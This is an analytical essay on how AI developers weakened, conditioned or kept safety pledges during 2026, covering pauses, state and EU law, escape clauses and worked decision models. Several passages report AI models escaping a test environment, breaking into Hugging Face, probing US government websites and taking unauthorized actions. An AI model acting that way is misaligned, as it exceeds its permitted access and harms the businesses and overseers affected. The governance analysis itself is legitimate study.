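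Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a cool dynamic but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. He also objects that a company racing to the top while racing to build superintelligence pulls others into both races.

### Who moved first?

Two of Anthropic's main rivals had already said that some of their safeguards could depend on what other developers did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt certain measures only if the rest of the field did too. That April, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. The update allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed,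 announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both companies made their changes at least ten months before Anthropic dropped its commitment, so Anthropic's reversal can't have caused them. Those earlier changes may have contributed to the reversal, since a promise to stop alone looks less attractive once competitors have said they might not match it.

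The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

This is good evidence of a general retreat, but it doesn't show that three of the four companies followed Anthropic. The reviewers also already had strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the seven share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers relied largely on public documents, which can show whether a company has changed its wording but are much less useful for finding out why.

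### The pauses of summer 2026

A few weeks after the index appeared, companies that had weakened their pledges began to pause. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own the same month.

On 14 August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework.

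For two weeks, OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release. Some of that training had restarted by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, most of which had resumed. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and within hours it paused training again. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed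 US government sites*).

These pauses count against the most pessimistic prediction about February, that nobody would pause for any reason once Anthropic gave up its commitment. They also qualify Karnofsky's view of voluntary policies, because OpenAI cited a threshold in its own framework as a reason to slow down. Its policy apparently helped bring about a pause, though a short one.

The pauses are weaker as signals of how careful the companies are, because even a careless company has good reasons to stop after its models have attacked another business. These reasons include lawsuits and the risk of a government crackdown.

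Outsiders also couldn't tell what OpenAI had given up. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes commenters who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so heavy it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that is short of computing power loses less by postponing a training run than one with idle chips.

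OpenAI's new monitoring might be a better signal, because the company has to keep paying for it. OpenAI estimates, according to Liu, that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A careless company would be tempted to save that money, but outsiders would need access to the company's systems to see whether it had.

### Six weeks in November

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model looks more like a signal in Spence's sense, because no accident forced it. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted proactively and had no credible concern that a safety or security incident had occurred.

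Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 to a company. A careful company loses 1 for each week of delay, because it values the safety work it does in the meantime, and a careless company loses 3. Over six weeks, the careful company loses 6, which is less than the reputation is worth, while the careless one loses 18. Only the careful company would accept a delay of four to nine weeks, so outsiders could tell the two apart. But if investors reward the delay so well that the careless company loses only 1 a week, it will delay too, and outsiders will learn nothing from the delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though one morning's price is a poor measure of what the company will lose over six weeks. A company with a long lead also loses less by delaying, so rivals might take a delay as a sign of confidence.

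A delay can be expensive without achieving much. Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining for six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect.

Lifland is more impressed by a less conspicuous step, even though it involves a shorter delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that, if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

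### OpenAI's offer of shared limits

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI within such limits. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they argued cautious companies would fall behind without such an agreement, and said OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

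This is how a company would talk in an assurance game, where it will hold back if the others do. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody settles those questions, a company can make the proposal without committing itself to anything.

Cheap talk can be uninformative even when everyone wants to cooperate, as Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In the assurance game above, a company that intends to race still gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if the rival races. A company will therefore say "we'll hold back" whatever it intends, and its rival should learn nothing from hearing it. People turned out to be more trusting when Gary Charness tested a similar game in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). Players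 who announced their intentions before choosing mostly cooperated. But they had small sums at stake, and the companies have trillions of dollars, so the companies will probably want to verify each other's claims.

By late summer, companies were asking for verification. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. In September, Anthropic called for a mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective". Lawfulness matters because competitors who agree to produce less can break antitrust law, so they may need the government's permission to take precautions together. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler says the industry needs predictable,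 verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The summer's pauses support Adler's complaint. Rivals could respond only after hearing about the pauses, which in Anthropic's case was weeks later.

### What the sequence shows about cause

Between February and November 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment, reviewers found that three other companies had weakened theirs, and both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down and asked for common rules. The dates alone are not enough to show that the February reversal spread through the industry, as a critic could say, or that companies became more willing to pause once pausing was no longer all-or-nothing, as a defender could say.

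OpenAI and Google DeepMind began the trend towards conditional pledges in 2025, before Anthropic's reversal. OpenAI's August announcement didn't prompt Anthropic's training pause if the pause began soon after the July incidents, as Anthropic's account suggests. But the announcement may have prompted Anthropic to disclose the pause.

Other causes of the pauses are easier to see, and each could have led to them regardless of Anthropic's policy. Both companies gave the July incidents as a reason for their first pauses. Some people in the industry credited the open letter instead, but Nolan reports that the incidents also prompted the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes his call for a slowdown partly to how fast AI had advanced since roughly that summer.

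Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had kept its commitment. With an unchanged RSP, Anthropic might have stopped for longer in August, and OpenAI might have matched the stop or tried to overtake Anthropic. Internal documents showing that a rival's board discussed the February change would be better evidence than any timeline. On current evidence, the effect on competitors could have been harmful, helpful or close to nothing. A negligible effect fits best with how few close observers had expected Anthropic to pause.

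### Two ways for a regulator to read it

A regulator can take a reversal to mean that companies' pledges are empty, or that companies can't keep people safe without a law. Karnofsky describes both readings of Anthropic's reversal. In the first, companies still describe what would make AI safe but don't plan to do it, so their descriptions are empty and a poor basis for policy. In the second, Anthropic has admitted that it can't keep the risks low without regulation. He thinks both are mostly true, and he would not have kept the old policy to hide that.

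Either reading could lead to a law, so the first does harm mainly if regulators also conclude that the danger is exaggerated. They might reason that no company that really feared a catastrophe would give up its promise to stop.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is serious, and that a company would drop its commitment 20 per cent of the time if the danger was serious and 80 per cent of the time if it was slight. After a reversal, the regulator should lower its estimate of serious danger to 20 per cent. But if it understands that competition would push the company to drop the commitment 70 per cent of the time even if the danger was serious, its estimate should fall only to 47 per cent. The company can therefore keep its warnings credible by explaining the competitive pressure clearly, which is much easier to do well before a crisis than during one.

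A company can also say it needs a law without doing anything to bring one about, so regulators should look at what it does. Twelve days before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. A company that wanted to avoid regulation probably wouldn't have made that donation, unless it expected a law to hurt its rivals more. Brockman, who now calls for limits on superintelligence, was an early funder of Leading the Future, a group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. He may have changed his mind, but a legislator could reasonably ask him whether he has.

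The US government has responded in both ways. In September, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". That month he also published an accord on AI safety practices signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The White House was evidently still willing to accept promises from companies that had weakened their earlier promises. By then, several states and the European Union had decided that such promises needed some legal backing.

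### When a voluntary framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made the previously voluntary safety framework a legal requirement for developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify how safe the models must be or when a company should pause, so each company largely writes the rules it must follow.

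New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, and they removed the ban.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

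| | If a company changes its framework | If it doesn't follow its framework |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
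| EU code of practice | It must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days | It loses its easiest proof of compliance with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Liu reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, or $1 million about every 11 minutes. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these companies three per cent of a year's revenue, which would be about $1.4 billion for Anthropic at its second-quarter rate.

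The EU code also contains something close to the commitment that Anthropic dropped. Signatories agree to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves and must justify the definition in their frameworks. A company can therefore still loosen its standard, but it must show the new one to an official who can object.

### How the law changes the choice of date

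These laws treat changing a promise differently from breaking one. In California, a company may lower its standards at any time if it publishes its reasons, but it breaks the law if it leaves the old standards in place and misses them. To stay within the law, a company therefore has to reverse before it first fails to follow its own framework, and it should act earlier still if it is unsure when that will happen.

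In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. If OpenAI had clarified the wording before the release, there would have been much less to dispute.

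The law doesn't prevent a late reversal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, and it was also rewriting the framework that contained that threshold. It said most of the framework dated from 2023. A company in that position can lawfully change the threshold just before a model crosses it and explain the change up to 30 days afterwards. It can no longer do so silently, so regulators will at least see the timing, but people who relied on the old version get no advance warning.

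Keeping a doubtful goal has also become riskier. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception should protect a company that honestly still hopes to meet its goal, but it may not protect one whose leaders have privately given up. For the second company, a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine would add $100,000 to the holding cost, which is negligible for a large company. A 1 per cent chance of a $1.4 billion fine in Europe would add $14 million. A legal case in either place could also make embarrassing documents public.

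The same rules discourage ambitious commitments, since a company can avoid breaking its framework by promising very little in it. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described the RSP as its voluntary policy, which could go further than the law. This separation leaves room for ambitious goals, but it also means California's duty to follow a framework may never have covered the commitment to pause. Anthropic still published the new RSP, with its reasons, on the day it took effect.

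Federal law could change the calculation again, though Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz quotes him as opposing any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause.

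If the law lets a regulator stop a release, the public depends less on a company's promise to stop itself, so dropping the promise does less damage. That gives a company a reason to keep a doubtful goal until such a law is in force. But legislators who believe the promise may see less need for the law, so a company that no longer expects to keep its promise should tell them while they are still drafting.

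## Escape clauses and partial withdrawals

An organisation that doubts its safety goal has choices besides keeping it unchanged or dropping it outright. It can keep the commitment but use an escape clause if the commitment becomes intolerable. It can promise to act only if its competitors do, or recommend the goal to the whole industry without promising to meet it. It can set a date to review the goal. Or it can quietly stop mentioning the goal.

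| Form | Option value it keeps | Credibility it costs | How an organisation can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | Nearly all, because the goal stands until the organisation uses the clause | Little at first, then an amount that depends on whether outsiders accept the reason | Stretch the clause to cover ordinary inconvenience |
| Condition on others | The chance of acting together, but not of acting alone | Some at once, among people who expected it to act alone | Choose a condition that others will never meet |
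| Recommendation to the industry | Whatever its continuing work and lobbying preserve | Almost as much as dropping the goal | Take credit for a standard it doesn't follow |
| Review date | All of it until the date, if the news arrives by then | Little, unless it keeps moving the date | Postpone the review, or quietly stop work before it |
| Silent lapse | Very little, because nobody is looking out for good news | None if nobody notices, and more than an open reversal if somebody does | Let people go on relying on a dead promise |

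A review date suits a goal whose prospects will become clearer at a known time. In 2010 governments agreed to review their 2°C climate limit between 2013 and 2015, and the review helped the case for adding the 1.5°C limit in Paris. People could see the decision coming and argue about it. But if people expect an organisation to drop its goal, they may stop preparing to meet it well before the review date.

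Anthropic came fairly close to a silent lapse in March 2025, when version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a commitment from the first version to define tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Within two months, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The changelog gives the reason that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels, and the same revision added new thresholds. But far fewer people read a changelog entry than heard the original promise.

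### The right price for an exception

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) shows how an escape clause can improve a commitment. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can override the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. In ordinary times overriding isn't worth the penalty, so the banker sets policy alone. After a large enough shock the government would override, and the banker, expecting this, gives way just enough to prevent it. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero, because otherwise the appointment commits the government to nothing, but limited, so that the government isn't stuck with the banker's policy in a disaster.

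The same reasoning applies to a promise to pause AI development. Suppose a pause would be worth 60 to society, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The company bears the whole cost but values the extra safety at only 10. If it can use its escape clause for free, it will pause only when pausing costs less than 10, and society gains an average of 5.5. If it can never use the clause, it will always pause, even when pausing costs more than 60, and society gains an average of 10. If using the clause costs the company 50, it will pause whenever pausing costs less than 60, and society gains an average of 18.

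The last figure assumes that somebody else receives the 50, as with a fine. If the 50 were wasted, society would lose 2 on average, whereas it gains 5.5 when the clause is free. A good clause should therefore make the company's loss benefit other people, as a frank warning does. A company that has to tell governments its models are dangerous loses customers and reputation, but the governments learn something they need to know.

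### Clauses that invite a crisis

An escape clause can also bring about the emergency it was meant for, as Maurice Obstfeld showed in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997). He considered a government that fixes its exchange rate but can devalue if it accepts a set political penalty. If workers and lenders expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages and interest rates, which makes the fixed rate more painful to keep. The government may then devalue after a shock that it would otherwise have withstood.

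Suppose the government's loss from devaluing is 50. Its loss from keeping the exchange rate is 20 after a mild shock and 80 after a severe one, and nine shocks in ten are mild. Fear of devaluation increases the loss from keeping the rate by up to 40, in proportion to how likely people think devaluation is. Two different expectations can then each prove correct. If people expect the government to devalue only after a severe shock, fear adds 4, so the loss from keeping the rate after a mild shock is 24 and the government keeps it. If they expect it to devalue after any shock, fear adds 40, so the loss from keeping the rate is 60 even after a mild shock and the government devalues.

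A higher exit cost solves the problem in this example. With an exit cost of 70, panic alone can't force the government to devalue after a mild shock, but the government will still devalue after a severe one. Any cost between 60 and 84 would work.

AI companies can create a similar trap if their escape clauses depend on each other's actions. Suppose two companies each promise to pause unless the other is about to go ahead without safeguards. If each expects the other to go ahead, both can invoke their clauses in good faith, even though both might have paused if each had expected the other to pause. Clauses about what a rival is about to do are especially vulnerable because a company can invoke them based on a forecast alone.

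Outsiders also have to be able to see the event that justifies an exception. If they can't, they must treat honest and dishonest uses alike. If they punish every use, the company may keep a harmful promise in a real emergency, and if they forgive every use, it can invoke the clause dishonestly without penalty. *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland, 1995) describes a clause that worked. Countries on the gold standard could stop exchanging banknotes for gold during a war, provided they later resumed at the old rate. Britain stopped in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed in 1821. Everyone could see the war, and nobody thought the government had started it to avoid paying out gold.

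A credible escape clause needs a trigger that outsiders can observe and the organisation can't easily bring about itself, and a penalty for using it. Climate overshoot has an observable trigger but no penalty, since governments can exceed the limit without having to declare it or pay anything.

### METR's proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the idea that Karnofsky helped to develop, included an escape clause with demanding conditions. Karnofsky reprints the clause in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company could keep building more capable models if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was "no longer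 safe". It would also have to say clearly that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe.

Under METR's escape clause, the company must give a warning, which is a demanding and useful requirement. The condition for invoking the clause is much weaker, because it depends on what the company believes about its rivals and on whether it has really tried everything else. METR also left the public off the list of people the company must tell, though a company with thousands of employees could hardly have kept such a declaration secret.

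### How Anthropic's clause grew

Anthropic's first clause was narrower than METR's. Williams and Freund quote it as applying in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help prevent it. Anthropic also ruled out ordinary competition as an excuse in that version, saying it would not count a model as safer merely because other companies' models were already dangerous, since that could start a race to the bottom. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, points out that the extreme emergency was the only case in which the policy mentioned communicating with governments.

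Few readers would have expected Anthropic to use the clause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

The clause became much broader in version 2. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

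This made the clause easier and less damaging to invoke than METR's. Anthropic no longer needed a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe, and it could act on a forecast about a rival, which is the weakness Obstfeld's model would predict. It didn't have to exhaust other options first or say that its own scaling was unsafe. Anthropic still couldn't have used the clause freely, since its board had to approve any change to the policy and the company had to publish the change before it took effect. But the clause was in a footnote to the rules for amending the policy, where people who relied on the promise could easily miss it.

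If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the same version let Anthropic use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking a model's answers on a dangerous subject or moving its weights to an isolated network. If Anthropic couldn't find any, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. This kind of flexibility is better because outsiders have to trust an organisation much less when it changes its methods but keeps the level of protection than when it lowers the level.

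### From exceptions to conditions

In version 3, Anthropic replaced the escape clause with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if it can't yet make that argument but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. If only one competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it where the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay.

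Anthropic's old policy required it to keep its safeguards unless it could show that a rival was dangerous, but the new one lets it go ahead unless it has strong evidence that all its rivals are safe. Such evidence is hard to get. If Anthropic were 80 per cent sure that each of four competitors was safe, and the four judgments were independent, it would be only 41 per cent sure that all of them were. Karnofsky admits that companies know little about each other's safeguards, or about models their rivals use only internally. He describes these commitments as signalling intentions and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both small.

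Anthropic arguably met half of the condition for pausing as the leader when it declared in November that it had reached the AI research threshold. The other half looks unattainable, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic kept its more ambitious goals as recommendations to the whole industry. Karnofsky wants the company to be able to hand them to governments if political support for regulation surges. He has in mind a system like US drug approval, in which developers would have to make a case that their risks were low. The goals could also become easier if governments cooperated. Under the recommendations in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), companies would not need to defend their model weights against countries that had joined a credible safety regime. A recommendation therefore preserves some of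 the value of waiting for governments to act. But it also lets a company look ambitious without committing itself to anything, so outsiders should judge the recommendation by how hard the company lobbies for it.

### Could Anthropic have held the new policy back?

Critics asked Karnofsky why Anthropic didn't draft version 3 and keep it in reserve until it had to use the escape clause. He concedes this would not obviously have been wrong, but leans against it for two reasons.

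He thinks it would have left Anthropic with two incompatible plans. Managers would have had to tell staff to follow the new Roadmap and ignore the RSP's safeguards, which would have cancelled much of the benefit of keeping the old policy. This is a good objection to holding back the Roadmap, because a company misleads the public if it says it is working towards one goal while telling its engineers to work towards another. It is a weaker objection to holding back the rest, because Anthropic could have agreed in advance what it would disclose in an emergency, and who would have to approve its decision to continue, without giving engineers a second list of tasks.

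Karnofsky also expects that nobody would have found the clause alarming. He says METR's wording was based on the assumption that companies would cross a single line, which would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. In practice he found a "grey zone", possibly very wide, in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but also can't show that it is high.

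How informative an emergency declaration is depends on when the company has to make it. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's models are seriously dangerous. If the company would declare an emergency 60 per cent of the time when they were and 5 per cent of the time when they weren't, a declaration should raise the officials' estimate to 75 per cent. If the company had to declare one whenever it couldn't rule out the danger, that 5 per cent might rise to 40, and a declaration should raise the estimate only to 27 per cent.

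Williams and Freund are more hopeful about dramatic action. They think an actual pause would have been a credible signal and might have spurred others to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not get the same reaction. Using an escape clause falls between the two, because the company admits the danger but carries on.

The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. Anthropic's declaration in November attracted little notice at first, but it was in an amended prospectus and did not describe the company's work as unsafe. OpenAI's pause in August attracted much more, but its models had just broken into another company's systems. Neither event tested METR's clause, which would have required a company to warn officials directly.

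Anthropic could have rewritten the clause to suit the grey zone, for instance by promising to tell governments, "We can no longer show that our models are safe, and we are continuing because others are." That statement would be true even without proof of an emergency, and officials would find it hard to dismiss as alarmism. Karnofsky says he would now tone down METR's language about immediate and unacceptable risk.

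Version 3 does require something similar in the Risk Reports. If Anthropic finds that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and defends its decisions partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. But Anthropic itself has to make that finding, and in the grey zone it might never do so. Mowshowitz sympathises with companies that can't name all their red lines in advance, but thinks it's a bad sign if they can't name any.

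### The Roadmap so far

Anthropic's Roadmap of nonbinding goals took over the old commitment's job of pushing the company to build safeguards. Karnofsky thinks it can still do that without the threat of a pause, because a missed goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. The dated log that Anthropic keeps, together with the original wording in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), gives these results up to 19 October 2026:

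| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects under way by 2 April |
| Report internally on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted it as met on 8 July |
| Study how isolated networks would work | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Moved once, then broadly met, with little work on physical security |
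| Build a prototype that links a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Keep Claude's training and behaviour in line with its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, partly met, then retired |
| Attack its own filters at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |

Five goals remain open. Anthropic is due to propose how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies by 15 December. By 1 January it aims to automate its investigations of cyberattacks that use its models, and to have AI systems search comprehensive records of its development work for problems. It is due to publish its framework on the pace of development, or explain why it hasn't, by 15 January. A broad programme of security improvements runs until July 2027, and the company expanded it in October to cover the physical security of its data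 centres.

This is a respectable record for eight months, even though Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach and assesses its own progress. The follow-up to the data report also shows a review date working on a small scale. Anthropic had promised to set a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't, and it made that announcement on time. It said it was already running a major project on the subject and didn't need a public deadline to motivate the work.

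Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it, but it may lower one if its priorities change. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to a change. In July, Anthropic reworded its promise to update Claude's published principles within 90 days of changing them internally. The 90 days now start only when it deploys a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can give the company more time to publish changes.

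The retired goal is the closest to a miss. Anthropic tested its safety arguments less than it had planned. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the principles, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews hadn't. It has not yet replaced the goal, so the Roadmap has had no dated goal devoted to alignment since 19 October. Three weeks later the company declared its AI research threshold met. Its plan for that threshold includes systematic alignment assessments, which it still carries out, but outsiders no longer have a deadline by which to judge whether those assessments have improved.

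## One decision rule, worked with numbers

Keeping a doubtful goal a little longer can lead to success, a forced reversal, or having to make the same choice later. A simple calculation can weigh these outcomes against what would be lost by dropping the goal today. Nobody has measured the inputs for a real goal, so the numbers are invented, but the calculation shows which inputs matter most and where disagreements about timing come from.

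### Keeping the goal for one more quarter

Suppose the organisation reviews its goal every three months. It can drop the goal today, or keep it for another quarter and drop it then if nothing has happened.

- q is the chance that the goal becomes reachable during the quarter.
- B is what the organisation gains, in that case, from having kept the goal.
- h is the chance that events force a reversal during the quarter. (In the earlier exit condition, h was the holding cost.)
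- c is the holding cost for the quarter.
- K is the cost of an orderly reversal.
- L is the larger cost of a forced reversal.
- d is the discount factor, the value today of 1 received next quarter.

K and L include any harm that follows from what competitors and regulators infer.

An organisation that drops the goal today gets −K. If it waits, it can expect

−c + d[qB − hL − (1 − q − h)K]

because it pays c for the quarter and then gains B, loses L or loses K. Waiting is better if this is more than −K, which rearranges to

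(1 − d)K + dq(B + K) − dh(L − K) > c

The first term is the saving from delaying the cost of a reversal for a quarter. The second is the chance of success times the value of success, which is B plus the K that the organisation never has to pay. The third is the risk of a forced reversal, which counts only the difference between L and K because the organisation would have paid K anyway. The total has to exceed the holding cost.

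Let K be 10, L 40, B 60, c 2 and d 0.98, which amounts to an interest rate of about 8 per cent a year. If q and h are both 5 per cent, the total is 2.16 and the organisation should wait. Each of the other rows changes one number.

| Case | Saved by putting off the reversal | Chance of success | Danger of a forced reversal | Total | Better choice when c is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q and h both 5% | 0.20 | 3.43 | −1.47 | 2.16 | Wait |
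| q is 3% | 0.20 | 2.06 | −1.47 | 0.79 | Drop |
| h is 10% | 0.20 | 3.43 | −2.94 | 0.69 | Drop |
| K will rise to 11 next quarter | −0.78 | 3.48 | −1.42 | 1.28 | Drop |
| K will fall to 8 next quarter | 2.16 | 3.33 | −1.57 | 3.92 | Wait |

In the last two rows, the organisation compares a cost of 10 today with a different cost later, so the first term becomes 10 minus 0.98 times the new cost. The result is very sensitive to the new cost. If an orderly reversal will cost just 2 per cent more next quarter, that is enough to make dropping the goal today the better choice.

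Small changes in the other quantities would also reverse the result. In the first row, waiting would be the worse choice if q were 4.7 per cent, if h were 5.6 per cent or if B were 56. Nobody can estimate the chance of a scientific breakthrough to within a third of a percentage point, so when the total is this close to c, either choice is defensible. The calculation is more useful when a range of plausible numbers gives the same answer. If the holding cost were 3, for instance, waiting a quarter would be the worse choice for any q up to 5 per cent and any h of 5 per cent or more.

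If the numbers in the first row never change, the organisation should keep waiting until the goal becomes reachable or events force a reversal. These outcomes are equally likely, and the wait lasts ten quarters on average. The organisation expects to lose 8.64 by waiting, which is better than losing 10 today, but it still has an even chance of a forced reversal.

### Looking more than one quarter ahead

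If waiting a quarter is better than dropping the goal now, dropping it now is a mistake. Dropping it now may still be a mistake if waiting one quarter is worse, because waiting two quarters could be better.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of when to stop, gives an example in which someone can stop today for 1, tomorrow for 0 or the day after for 2. A person who looks only one day ahead stops today and misses the 2.

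The same can happen with a safety goal. Suppose q is 3 per cent this quarter, as in the table's second row, but will be 15 per cent next quarter because an important study is due. Waiting one quarter and then dropping the goal is 1.21 worse than dropping it now, but waiting two quarters is about 5.1 better. A manager who considered only one more quarter at a time would therefore abandon the goal just before the study came out.

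Looking one period ahead is enough in what mathematicians call the monotone case, where once stopping beats waiting one more period, it still does in every later period, whatever happens in between. A problem is monotone if the expected gain from waiting one more period never rises (Christensen and Irle, 2017, *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems*).

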